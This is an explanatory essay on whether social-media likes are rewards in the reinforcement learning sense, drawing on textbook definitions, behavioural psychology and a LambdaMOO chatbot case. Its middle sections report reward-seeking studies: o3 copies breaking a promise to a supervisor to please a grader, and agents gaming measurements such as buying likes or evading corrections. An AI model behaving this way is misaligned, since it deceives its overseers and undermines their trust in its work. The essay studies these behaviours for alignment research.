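# Whether likes, dislikes and highlights are rewards in the reinforcement learning sense

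## What reinforcement learning means by a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to maximize the sum over time of a number called the reward. Likes, dislikes, highlights and shares are engagement signals, which are recorded clicks people make in response to what others post online. People often call these clicks rewards, which is reasonable in everyday speech because a like is usually pleasant to get. The word has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, and a click may or may not fit it.

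When a baker posts a photograph of a loaf and a stranger likes it, the platform stores the like, which can then reach several agents. The baker may see it, feel pleased and post more bread. The platform's ranking system, the program that decides which posts appear at the top of each user's feed, may count the like in favour of having shown the stranger this photograph. Months later, a company may train a language model on a file of posts and their like counts that includes this one.

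Whether a click is like a reward can only be answered for a particular agent. The same click may give the baker a small pleasure, or nothing at all if she never looks. For the ranking system it may be a number that changes the result of a formula, and for the language model it may be a couple of digits in a long text.

### Agents, actions and returns

The usual definitions come from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) reinforcement learning textbook. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. For a ranking system, the state might be a reader's history and the posts on offer, the action the choice of post for the top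 slot, and the reward 1 if the reader clicks the heart and 0 otherwise.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Formally, a policy gives a probability for each possible action in each state. For example, the agent might show the loaf with probability 0.3 to a reader who has lately been looking at cakes. In this framework, learning means changing the policy as a result of experience.

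Sutton and Barto define rewards as "special numerical values that the agent seeks to maximize over time". The last two words matter, because the agent's goal is the long-run total and not the next reward. They call that total the return, and usually write it with a discount:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per like, ten likes on the next step add 10 to the return, while ten likes two steps after that add 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A ranking system built that way would show whatever gets the next click, even if the reader then stays away for a week. As γ approaches 1, the rewards lost during that week count for more. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction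 never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

The reward hypothesis is the rather bold proposal that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Sutton and Barto are less sure in the lecture slides for their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. They answer "Maybe not" to the question of whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, though they find it surprisingly flexible.

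### Learning from a prediction error

An agent cannot see its future return, so most reinforcement learning methods have it keep a value estimate, which is a forecast of the reward that will follow a situation or an action. Haas illustrates the difference between value and reward with a cup of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Similarly, waiting for good light before photographing a loaf earns no likes but can have a high value if likes tend to follow.

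The simplest rule for learning a value estimate is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current estimate, r is the reward that has just arrived, and the arrow means "becomes". The difference r − V is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves.

Suppose a program writes posts, and its designer has made the reward equal to the number of likes each post gets. The program has never posted about bread, and its estimate for bread posts starts at V = 0. It then posts about bread and gets ten likes, so r = 10 and the prediction error is 10 − 0 = 10. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. This lasting change in the estimate is called an update. If the program tends to choose actions with higher estimates, it will now be somewhat more likely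 to post about bread.

The first loaf's ten likes raised the estimate only from 0 to 1. If a second loaf also gets ten likes, the error is 9 and the estimate rises to 1.9. A third raises it to 2.71. The steps shrink as the estimate approaches 10, and if it were already 10, another ten likes would not change it. The error can also be negative without anyone clicking dislike. If the estimate is 1.9 and the next loaf gets no likes, the error is −1.9 and the estimate drops to 1.71.

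Under this rule, an old reward's weight in the estimate shrinks with each update but never reaches zero. A reward that arrived k updates before the latest one has a weight of α(1 − α)^k, so the first loaf's ten likes contribute 1 to the estimate at first, 0.9 after the second loaf and 0.81 after the third. This will matter for likes that people later take back. A large α makes the agent respond quickly to changing tastes, but also to noise. A designer who wants a plain average of all past rewards can instead set α to 1/n for the nth reward.

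The rule as written forecasts only the immediate reward. To forecast a whole return, many algorithms replace r with r + γV′, where V′ is the value estimate for the next state. This method of using a later forecast to correct an earlier one is called temporal-difference learning. Haas explains it with a weather example. Suppose you put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90% on Monday, then at 60% on Tuesday. You can lower Monday's forecast on Tuesday, without waiting until Saturday to find out how wrong it was.

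### Where the agent ends

As a general rule, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent and part of its environment. The environment therefore includes parts of the body, such as a robot's motors and sensors or a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

Whatever computes the reward also belongs to the environment. Sutton and Barto presume that people, animals and robots compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count those rewards as external because the reward defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left to learn. In this technical sense, the pleasure the baker feels when she sees a heart comes from her environment, although it happens in her brain, and she cannot simply decide to feel it about a loaf that nobody liked.

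The boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. The baker may know exactly which photographs strangers like and still struggle to take one, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. Buying likes from a click farm doesn't move the boundary, because it is just another action, and she still can't control whatever in her turns likes into pleasure.

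A single body or company can also contain several agents. Sutton and Barto's slides describe a whole animal or robot as many reinforcement learning agents along with other components, and each agent has its own boundary. A platform might run one agent that chooses the topics for a feed and another that chooses posts within a topic. A like could then be a reward for the second agent and never reach the first.

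Some writers place the reward inside the agent rather than in the environment. In the opening diagram of *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's (2025) survey of the field, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its own goal. Mathewson (2024) compares the two arrangements in *The Reward Problem*. When the reward belongs to the agent, whoever builds the environment doesn't have to design one, but researchers can no longer compare different agents against one standard, as they can when the reward belongs to the environment. Even when the reward is internal, Mathewson writes, the agent cannot directly modify its reward function within its own lifetime, because a slower process akin to evolution shapes it. The two arrangements therefore differ less than the diagrams suggest, since both keep the reward out of the agent's direct control.

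### Reinforcers, punishment and extinction

Psychologists define their own central term, reinforcer, differently. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* for a textbook on learning and behaviour defines it as any consequence of a behaviour that strengthens the behaviour or makes the organism more likely to repeat it. This definition involves neither a number nor a goal. Likes are reinforcers for the baker if they lead her to post more, but not if her posting stays the same, even if she enjoys them.

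Andrew Barto also revised an encyclopedia entry by the psychologist Charles Catania. In *Reinforcement*, Catania and Barto (2018) warn that "reward" is not a synonym for "reinforcer", because people can speak of delivering a reward without any evidence that it affects behaviour. They also insist that a consequence reinforces a behaviour only if it increases the same behaviour that produced it. If a rat's lever presses bring a shock that only makes the rat jump more, the shock has reinforced neither the pressing nor the jumping. Likewise, if hearts on the baker's photographs only make her argue more in the comments, they have reinforced neither her posting nor her arguing.

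B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to develop this approach, allowed only one way to find out whether an event, such as a like, reinforces behaviour. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page for *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, he says to observe how often the behaviour occurs, make the event depend on it, and look for a change in frequency. The result applies only to that organism under those conditions. Skinner also noted, in a passage available as *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, that we often begin by asking what reinforces us, and that this frequently goes wrong. A designer's own love of getting likes is therefore little evidence that likes reinforce the baker's behaviour.

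Punishment, the inverse of reinforcement, is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. A dislike punishes posting only if it makes the baker post less. In negative reinforcement, by contrast, a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes or prevents something unpleasant. If the baker finds that deleting a post stops the dislikes, and she starts deleting posts more often, her deleting has been negatively reinforced. A negative reward in reinforcement learning is a number below zero, such as −1 for a dislike, and is different from both punishment and negative reinforcement.

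Extinction is the weakening of a learned behaviour when the reinforcer stops coming. The glossary from Oxford University Press applies the word to both the procedure and its result. Suppose a platform hides all likes from their recipients, and the baker, who used to post for the likes, gradually posts less, although nothing unpleasant has happened to her. The nearest counterpart in the update rule is a run of zero rewards, each of which moves V a tenth of the way to 0 when α is 0.1.

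Reinforcement learning textbooks define a reward by what the agent is supposed to maximise, while psychologists define a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour. A like can meet one definition without meeting the other, and people disagree about which should decide whether it is a reward.

### Reward, reward function, reward model and observation

A click on a heart is an event, and it becomes a reward only when a reward function assigns it a number. One designer might write a rule that gives 1 for a like, −1 for a dislike and 0 for silence. Another might give 1 for a like and 5 for a share. The click is the same in both cases, but it makes up a different part of what the agent is meant to pursue. Such choices have large effects on what an agent learns. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers trained an agent to race cars in the game Gran Turismo. When they rewarded only progress along the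 track, the agent could learn to sit behind a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision. It learned to overtake once the researchers added a reward for passing.

In those cases a person writes the function by hand. A reward model is a program that learns to predict people's judgements so that its predictions can be used in their place. Engineers might collect a million posts with their likes and dislikes and train a program to predict how people would respond to a new one. The program might predict a 0.7 chance of a like for a post that nobody has seen, and a second program, which writes posts, would receive 0.7 as its reward. Mathewson gives a practical reason for using a reward model, which is that people are sometimes noisy, lazy or inconsistent, and a model can smooth out their feedback.

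The stranger's original like then becomes a training example for the reward model, and the writing program may never receive it. Catania and Barto describe the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each example comes with the desired output, and the like is that output when the reward model trains on it. A reinforcement learning system gets only an evaluation of what it did. The writing program receives a score of 0.7 for its post, with no information about what it should have written instead.

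An observation is information that the agent receives about the world. In Murphy's scheme, the agent uses each observation to update its internal state, then passes that state to its policy, which picks the next action. Suppose the posting program reads "14 likes" under its last post and follows it with another on the same subject. The likes have changed what it does next, but its policy may be unchanged, since a fixed policy can pick different actions in different states. The count is an observation here, and it is also a reward only if the program's designer has fed it, through a reward function, into the number that the program is meant to maximise.

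Rewards are harder to distinguish from observations in people, because no designer has built a separate channel for rewards. Haas quotes the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield, who argue that for living creatures rewards are sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple, and that the creature has to infer their value. On that account, the baker receives a small red shape on a screen, and her own brain has to supply any reward in it.

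## Rival accounts of what makes a signal a reward

Researchers disagree about what turns a signal such as a like into a reward. There are at least six accounts, and they differ on whether the baker's likes are rewards. Some of them are compatible, because an account of how a reward changes a learner and an account of what that learner wants can both be true.

### Whatever strengthens behaviour

On the psychologists' account, likes are rewards for the baker if they make her post more. This account is the easiest to test because nobody has to ask how she feels about likes. In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1950) gave a reason for leaving feelings out, which is that people often can't put their motives into words and rats can't report theirs at all. A baker who insists that she doesn't care about likes may still post more when she gets them.

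The law of effect is the principle that behaviour grows stronger when certain consequences follow it. Critics have long complained that it is circular. For example, someone might say that a baker posts more because likes reinforce posting, when the only evidence that likes reinforce posting is that she posts more. In *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) reported a caricature of the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it", which he thought probably unfair. His more serious point was that researchers who can identify a reward only by watching it produce learning can't then cite it as the cause of that learning.

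Meehl replied with a story about a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure and watches a rat run through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it almost always turns right. Turning right brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and also leads it to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, and that their effect depends heavily on how long ago the rat last ate.

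The Martian now has a law about seeds and right turns. This law could have been false, so it isn't true by definition. The Martian then tries the seeds on other behaviour and finds that they also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Meehl called such a reinforcer trans-situational, and he called the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational the Weak Law of Effect. If the Weak Law holds, one experiment with seeds lets the Martian predict the results of many others. Explaining a lever press by the seeds is then no more circular than saying that a door closes because it has a spring on it.

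The law has exceptions. Meehl thought it would be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reinforcer, because the cat would eat the liver. But an experimenter can identify the competing behaviour in such cases, and the law remains useful elsewhere.

The Weak Law predicts that if likes strengthen the baker's posting of photographs, they will also strengthen other things she can learn to do, such as answering comments or reviewing flour, when she gets likes for doing them. If likes strengthened only her posting of bread photographs, calling them reinforcers would add little to the record of what she had posted.

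Under Meehl's definition, a stimulus is a reinforcer for someone if it strengthens at least one behaviour they can learn. Likes can therefore be reinforcers for a baker who already posts every morning, even if another ten likes one day don't make her post more.

### A number supplied by the world

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat reward as an input from outside the agent, like light or sound. In his lecture slides, Sutton calls it "a special scalar part of the sensation", where a scalar is a single number. Likes fit this account easily because platforms already count them.

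*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that future AI agents will learn mostly from their own experience and less from human data. In a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton list likes alongside profit, exam results, hunger and energy consumption as signals that could provide a basis for these agents' rewards.

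The best argument in "Reward Is Enough" is that pursuing even one simple signal in a complicated world may require many abilities. A program that learned only from likes might have to become good at photography, timing and guessing what strangers find funny, and nobody would have to grade those skills separately.

Silver and Sutton think a general-purpose assistant needs more than one fixed signal. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit what a user asks for. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The system would then use the user's satisfaction to adjust the reward function itself. A like could therefore enter such a system in two places, as a signal for the agent to increase or as feedback on whether the agent is increasing the right signals.

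Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that an agent can raise a measurement without achieving what the measurement stands for. An agent whose reward is the number of steps on a fitness tracker could take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker. A program rewarded for likes on its posts could buy them. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback will expose such mistakes and correct the reward function over time. Byrnes accepts that such corrections work well today, but expects them to fail once an agent can plan how to avoid people's corrections.

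This is a strong objection to calling likes a *good* reward, but it doesn't show that they aren't a reward. An agent that learned to shake the tracker would still have learned from the number its designers gave it. The bigger difficulty for the account is that the world supplies too many candidates for the reward. A platform records the time of each post and the length of each caption along with the likes, and nothing in these numbers makes one of them the reward. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the reward function has to select it.

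### Something the agent makes for itself

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that all of an animal's rewards are produced inside its body. They place the "critic", which evaluates the agent and sends it rewards, inside the animal but outside the part that learns. They consider the usual picture, which puts the critic in the outside world, misleading when applied to animals. On their account, the outside world supplies only sensations, so two people who get the same like can get different rewards.

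This raises the question of why a brain would reward one thing and not another. Singh and colleagues answer it with a definition of the best reward function for a given agent:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of an agent that learns from r over its lifetime, and F(h) is the agent's fitness, a score for how well it did over that lifetime. E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The agent never sees F. A process like evolution selects r based on the fitness of the agents that learn from it.

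They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced fitter agents than any reward function based on hunger alone. The best one penalised thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

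In another experiment, food appeared only in boxes, and only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes before there was any food, so they already knew how when the food appeared. An observer might have called the early box-opening curiosity or play.

A human taste for approval could have a similar origin. If approval tended to lead to food, protection or mates, evolution could have made it rewarding in itself, and a like might now trigger the same response. The experiments show that this kind of process is possible, but not whether it happened in humans.

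The heart may also merely predict a reward for the baker without being one. Suppose likes usually bring customers to her shop, so that seeing a heart puts her in a situation with an estimated value of V′ = 5. If r = 0, V = 0 and γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference error r + γV′ − V is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Her estimate of the value of posting rises even though the heart gave no reward. A psychologist would call the heart a secondary reinforcer and would expect it to no longer reinforce her posting if the customers stopped coming.

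This account may make it too easy to find rewards. If a reward is whatever an agent makes of an event, someone could claim that a thermostat has a private interpretation of likes. Singh and colleagues' definition limits this by requiring a reward function to produce a number that drives learning, so an interpretation that drives no learning isn't a reward. The limit is easy to apply to a program but harder to apply to the baker, because researchers have to infer her inner numbers from what she does.

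### Something that changes the learner

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what a reward does during training. In a policy-gradient method, the agent is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights directly so as to make some actions more probable. The simplest version of the rule is

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The reward r only sets how far they move. If a bread post gets ten likes, the update towards posting bread is ten times as large as it would be for one like. The network's input is the situation s, and the reward need not appear in it anywhere.

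Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) makes the same point with dogs. Ringer thinks training a model is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others, than like the usual picture of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The eventual dogs sit on command even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

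On this account, a program trained on likes does not necessarily seek likes. Ringer's example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had both earned the reward in training, so the reward had favoured them equally. Similarly, if all of a program's popular posts showed bread in morning light, training might make it favour bread, morning light or likes.

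Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A posting program of this kind would prefer a thousand fake likes to a post that people loved but whose likes weren't counted. He gives several reasons to expect that trained agents mostly won't be reward optimizers. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to the action, and an agent that has never thought about rewards has no such thoughts to strengthen. Training that selects for high reward also need not produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around doing so. And an agent that already cares about collecting rubbish has a reason not to seize its own reward button, since doing so might change it into one that no longer collects rubbish.

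Several commenters on the essay objected. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training will favour the first approach. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the intended task. Likes are surely such a case, because people like posts for many reasons besides quality. Byrnes was more sympathetic, but would have softened "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". An agent might come to have the task, the reward, or both as its goal.

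In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free method learns which actions to take without learning to predict their consequences. A model-based agent does predict consequences. If it uses predicted reward to choose its actions, it is much more natural to say that it aims at reward.

Even the restricted claim is incomplete, because a model-free method can produce a network that adapts to changes in reward without further training. Suppose a program chooses whether to post bread or cake, and only bread gets likes. A network without memory can learn to post bread, but if engineers then freeze its weights and tastes change, it will keep posting bread. Suppose the engineers give another network the history of its likes as an input and train it through many changes of taste. It can learn to switch after a few unpopular posts, and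 it will still do so after they freeze its weights. For this second network, likes are rewards during training and only observations afterwards, but its behaviour depends on them in both periods.

Turner has since defended the essay by separating two things that people call reward hacking. One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its own tests. The other is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting it. His essay was about the second, and he thinks nearly all the observed cases are the first. But he concedes a mistake. Language models are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't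 expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

### Models that seek their grader's approval

Until recently there was little evidence about what trained language models aim at, partly because a model that aims to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) usually behaves the same as one that aims to do the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

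They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that graders prefer one coding style and users another. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the grader opposes it)

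A gap of zero means that the model favors neither side. The opposing preference matters because, when the documents in early experiments described only one party's taste, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model could then adopt the grader's style in order to please users. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

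They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

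This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader thinks. It doesn't quite contradict Turner, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, which includes pleasing the grader only to protect some other goal. In the promise test, the model also finishes the task it was working on, so it never has to choose reward over the task. Some of their examples come closer to Turner's definition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late copy of o3 that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after seeing a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers.

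The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Other researchers are working out when to expect it. *Trait Hitchhiking* is the name of one line of work, which borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait as

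ΔT = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where s measures how much of the trait an output has, w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a program's posts contain an exclamation mark, and these happen to get more likes. If an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 1, so the share of posts with exclamation marks rises from 50% to 60%. Nobody set out to reward exclamation marks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation tracked such changes very well in a small simulated policy, where traits that correlated with reward spread and traits that correlated negatively with it declined.

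Seeking reward could spread in the same way. Posting bread earns likes only where people like bread, but working out what will score well can earn them anywhere. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, concludes that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Turner had raised the possibility in 2022, noting that a broad range of tasks might all strengthen thoughts about reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

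Reward may not be the only such target. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all lead a program to do as well as possible in training. For example, a program that aimed to survive its next round of training might collect likes as diligently as one that aimed for the likes themselves.

### What the agent aims at

The opposite approach is to start from the agent's goals and call whatever measures success at them the reward. The most ambitious form of this idea is the reward hypothesis, which reduces all goals to maximising a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

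Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when it holds. Four of their conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them. And no prospect may be so good or bad that tiny chances of it outweigh everything else. The remaining condition concerns time. If u measures how good a future is, t is a single event, and A and B are two possible futures that could follow it, then

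u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The event t may scale the difference between the two futures by a factor γ(t), but it may not reverse their order. When all five conditions hold, there is a reward r such that u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from event to event.

A baker who values variety can violate the condition on time, since she would prefer a week of cakes after posting bread but a week of bread after posting a cake. A designer can often fix this by letting the reward depend on what the baker remembers posting. Even then, the theorem shows only that some number represents the agent's preferences, not that this number is a count of likes or that the agent ever receives it as a signal.

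Some cognitive scientists start from goals. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, write that goals are arguably the fundamental construct behind any intelligent behaviour. On a goal-based view of reward, a like is rewarding to a baker who wants strangers' approval, but not to one who posts recipes so that her daughter will have them. This view matches how people usually explain themselves, and it makes sense of why they react so differently to the same like.

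The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx raises two problems for the goal-based account. The first is where goals come from. People seem to acquire new goals by learning, but learning needs something to aim at, which goals were supposed to provide. The second, he argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), is that a goal like proving a famous conjecture and a simple reinforcer like calories play very different roles in a mind, so it is odd to call them both reward. A defender could reply that people start with a few inborn goals and build the rest on them. That would stop the regress, but the inborn signals would then fill most of the role of reward, and the view would closely resemble Singh and colleagues'.

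### Evidence of something the agent cannot see

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have expected a reward to be both a simple signal that updates an agent's estimates and the thing the agent ultimately tries to achieve. He proposes that these are separate in people and animals. The signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which is what the mind aims at. He compares this to eyesight, where signals from the retina are evidence of how far away a tree is but are not the distance itself.

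He offers this partly as an alternative to the innate-signal view, on which rewards are the inborn signals that things like food, sex and injury set off. If that view were right, he argues, science and love would be mere means of producing such signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly. Yet people regard compulsive scrolling as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they think about it. A defender of inborn signals could answer that in Singh and colleagues' experiments, evolution could make many things rewarding in themselves, including exploration. This helps explain how science and love could be more than means, but the view would still imply that the best possible life is spent pressing the button.

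In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes how much basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) the agent gets when it takes action a in situation s and arrives in situation s′. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

The agent then estimates a situation's value by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A standard reinforcement learning problem is the special case in which the signal and the target are the same number.

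Suppose the baker thinks there is a 50% chance that her new style of photograph is worth pursuing. She expects a stranger to like a photograph with probability 0.8 if the style is worth pursuing and 0.2 if it isn't. After one like, her belief rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If she then learns that her brother bought the like, she can reason that it would have arrived whether or not the style was worth pursuing, and return to 50%. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source.

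An agent doesn't need Bayes' rule to learn in this way. It can put the observation o into the ordinary temporal-difference rule in place of the reward. A sufficient condition for this to work, when the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation, is that the signal be right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true value of θ. The estimates then converge on the true values, even if each signal is very noisy. They don't converge if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is the taste of sugar. If likes were merely erratic, the baker could learn from them in the long run. But if strangers always liked cute photographs more than good ones, she would learn the wrong thing, and more likes wouldn't help.

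An agent with beliefs about where its signals come from can discount a like it bought, but an agent that follows the simple rule of adding o to an estimate can't. De Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational agent wouldn't manufacture its own rewards, one of the view's main attractions, therefore applies only to agents that can reason about their evidence.

De Font-Reaulx defines "basic value" by the role it plays in regulating motivation, and denies that it involves any mysterious objective goodness. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. Kurt's psychology makes sense whether or not anything in the world is holy.

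A more worrying problem is how to find out what an agent's basic value is. Someone who eats too much sugar might be aiming at health with a misleading signal or at sweetness with an accurate one, and the updates would be the same in both cases. De Font-Reaulx can point to what happens on reflection. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, which suggests that sweetness wasn't the target. But this sort of evidence will often be missing, especially in simple agents. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the extreme case, in which two situations have different rewards but no experiment could tell the agent which one it was in. It recommends defining rewards in terms of observable consequences, which would rule such cases out.

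### Four questions about a click

Much of the disagreement is about four questions that someone could investigate for a particular click. The first is which agent learns from it. The same like may reach several agents, and showing that it changes one doesn't show that it changes the others.

The second question is whether the learner's update uses a number derived from the click. An engineer can usually settle this by reading the training code if the learner is a program, but not if the learner is a person.

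The third question is whether behaviour changes as predicted, which is the main evidence researchers have in studies of people. If likes are reinforcers, people should post more often when likes depend on posting and less often when the likes stop, and likes should also be able to strengthen other behaviour. A change in behaviour alone doesn't show that likes are reinforcers, because likes can affect what an agent does next without changing its policy.

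The fourth question is whether the agent aims at the signal. Testing this requires separating the signal from what normally comes with it, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents. The baker, for example, might be offered a choice between a hundred likes from fake accounts and a hundred strangers who enjoy her photograph but never click. An agent can aim at likes without learning from them. A program that has finished training and is told to get as many likes as possible may pursue them effectively, even though no like changes its weights.

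## Cobot, a program rewarded by members of an online community

In May 2000, researchers from AT&T Labs gave members of an online community two commands for training a program named Cobot, one to reward it and one to punish it. The researchers designed these signals as rewards and logged all of them for five months.

The community, LambdaMOO, is set in a mansion described entirely in text. Its members built the rooms and objects, and they act by typing verbs. For example, when a user types "comfort buster", everyone sees a line saying that she comforts Buster. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, where there were usually five to twenty people.

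Cobot was already popular there. It kept count of who did what to whom, and people liked to ask it who their closest playmates were. It could also hold simple conversations, but only when someone else started them. *Cobot* describes how Isbell, Shelton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to let the program act unprompted. They didn't write rules for when it should speak up because they expected such rules to be inaccurate and to become outdated quickly.

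### From a hug to a number

Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions, one of which was to stay silent. Four others raised sports or politics, either by proposing the topic or by quoting a sentence about it from the *Boston Globe*. Two began a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces, for example, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky and everyone who agrees joins in. The last two were to remark on the mood of the room and to introduce two users Cobot had never observed interacting.

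Cobot's observations were mostly social statistics, which it kept separately for each user. They included how active the user was, how many of the user's usual playmates were in the room, how often people had recently typed verbs such as "grin" and "smile", and whether anyone had just held a roll call. One feature was always on when the user was present, so it captured the user's preferences that didn't depend on the situation.

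Anyone could use the new verbs at any time, typing "reward" to give Cobot a positive number or "punish" to give it a negative one. The researchers also counted some verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them smaller numbers. If a user responded to the same action several times, the numbers added up.

Cobot could take nine kinds of action. It credited each number to its most recent action and to the situation in which it had taken that action, counting every number that arrived before the next action. The algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as reinforcement learning algorithms commonly do.

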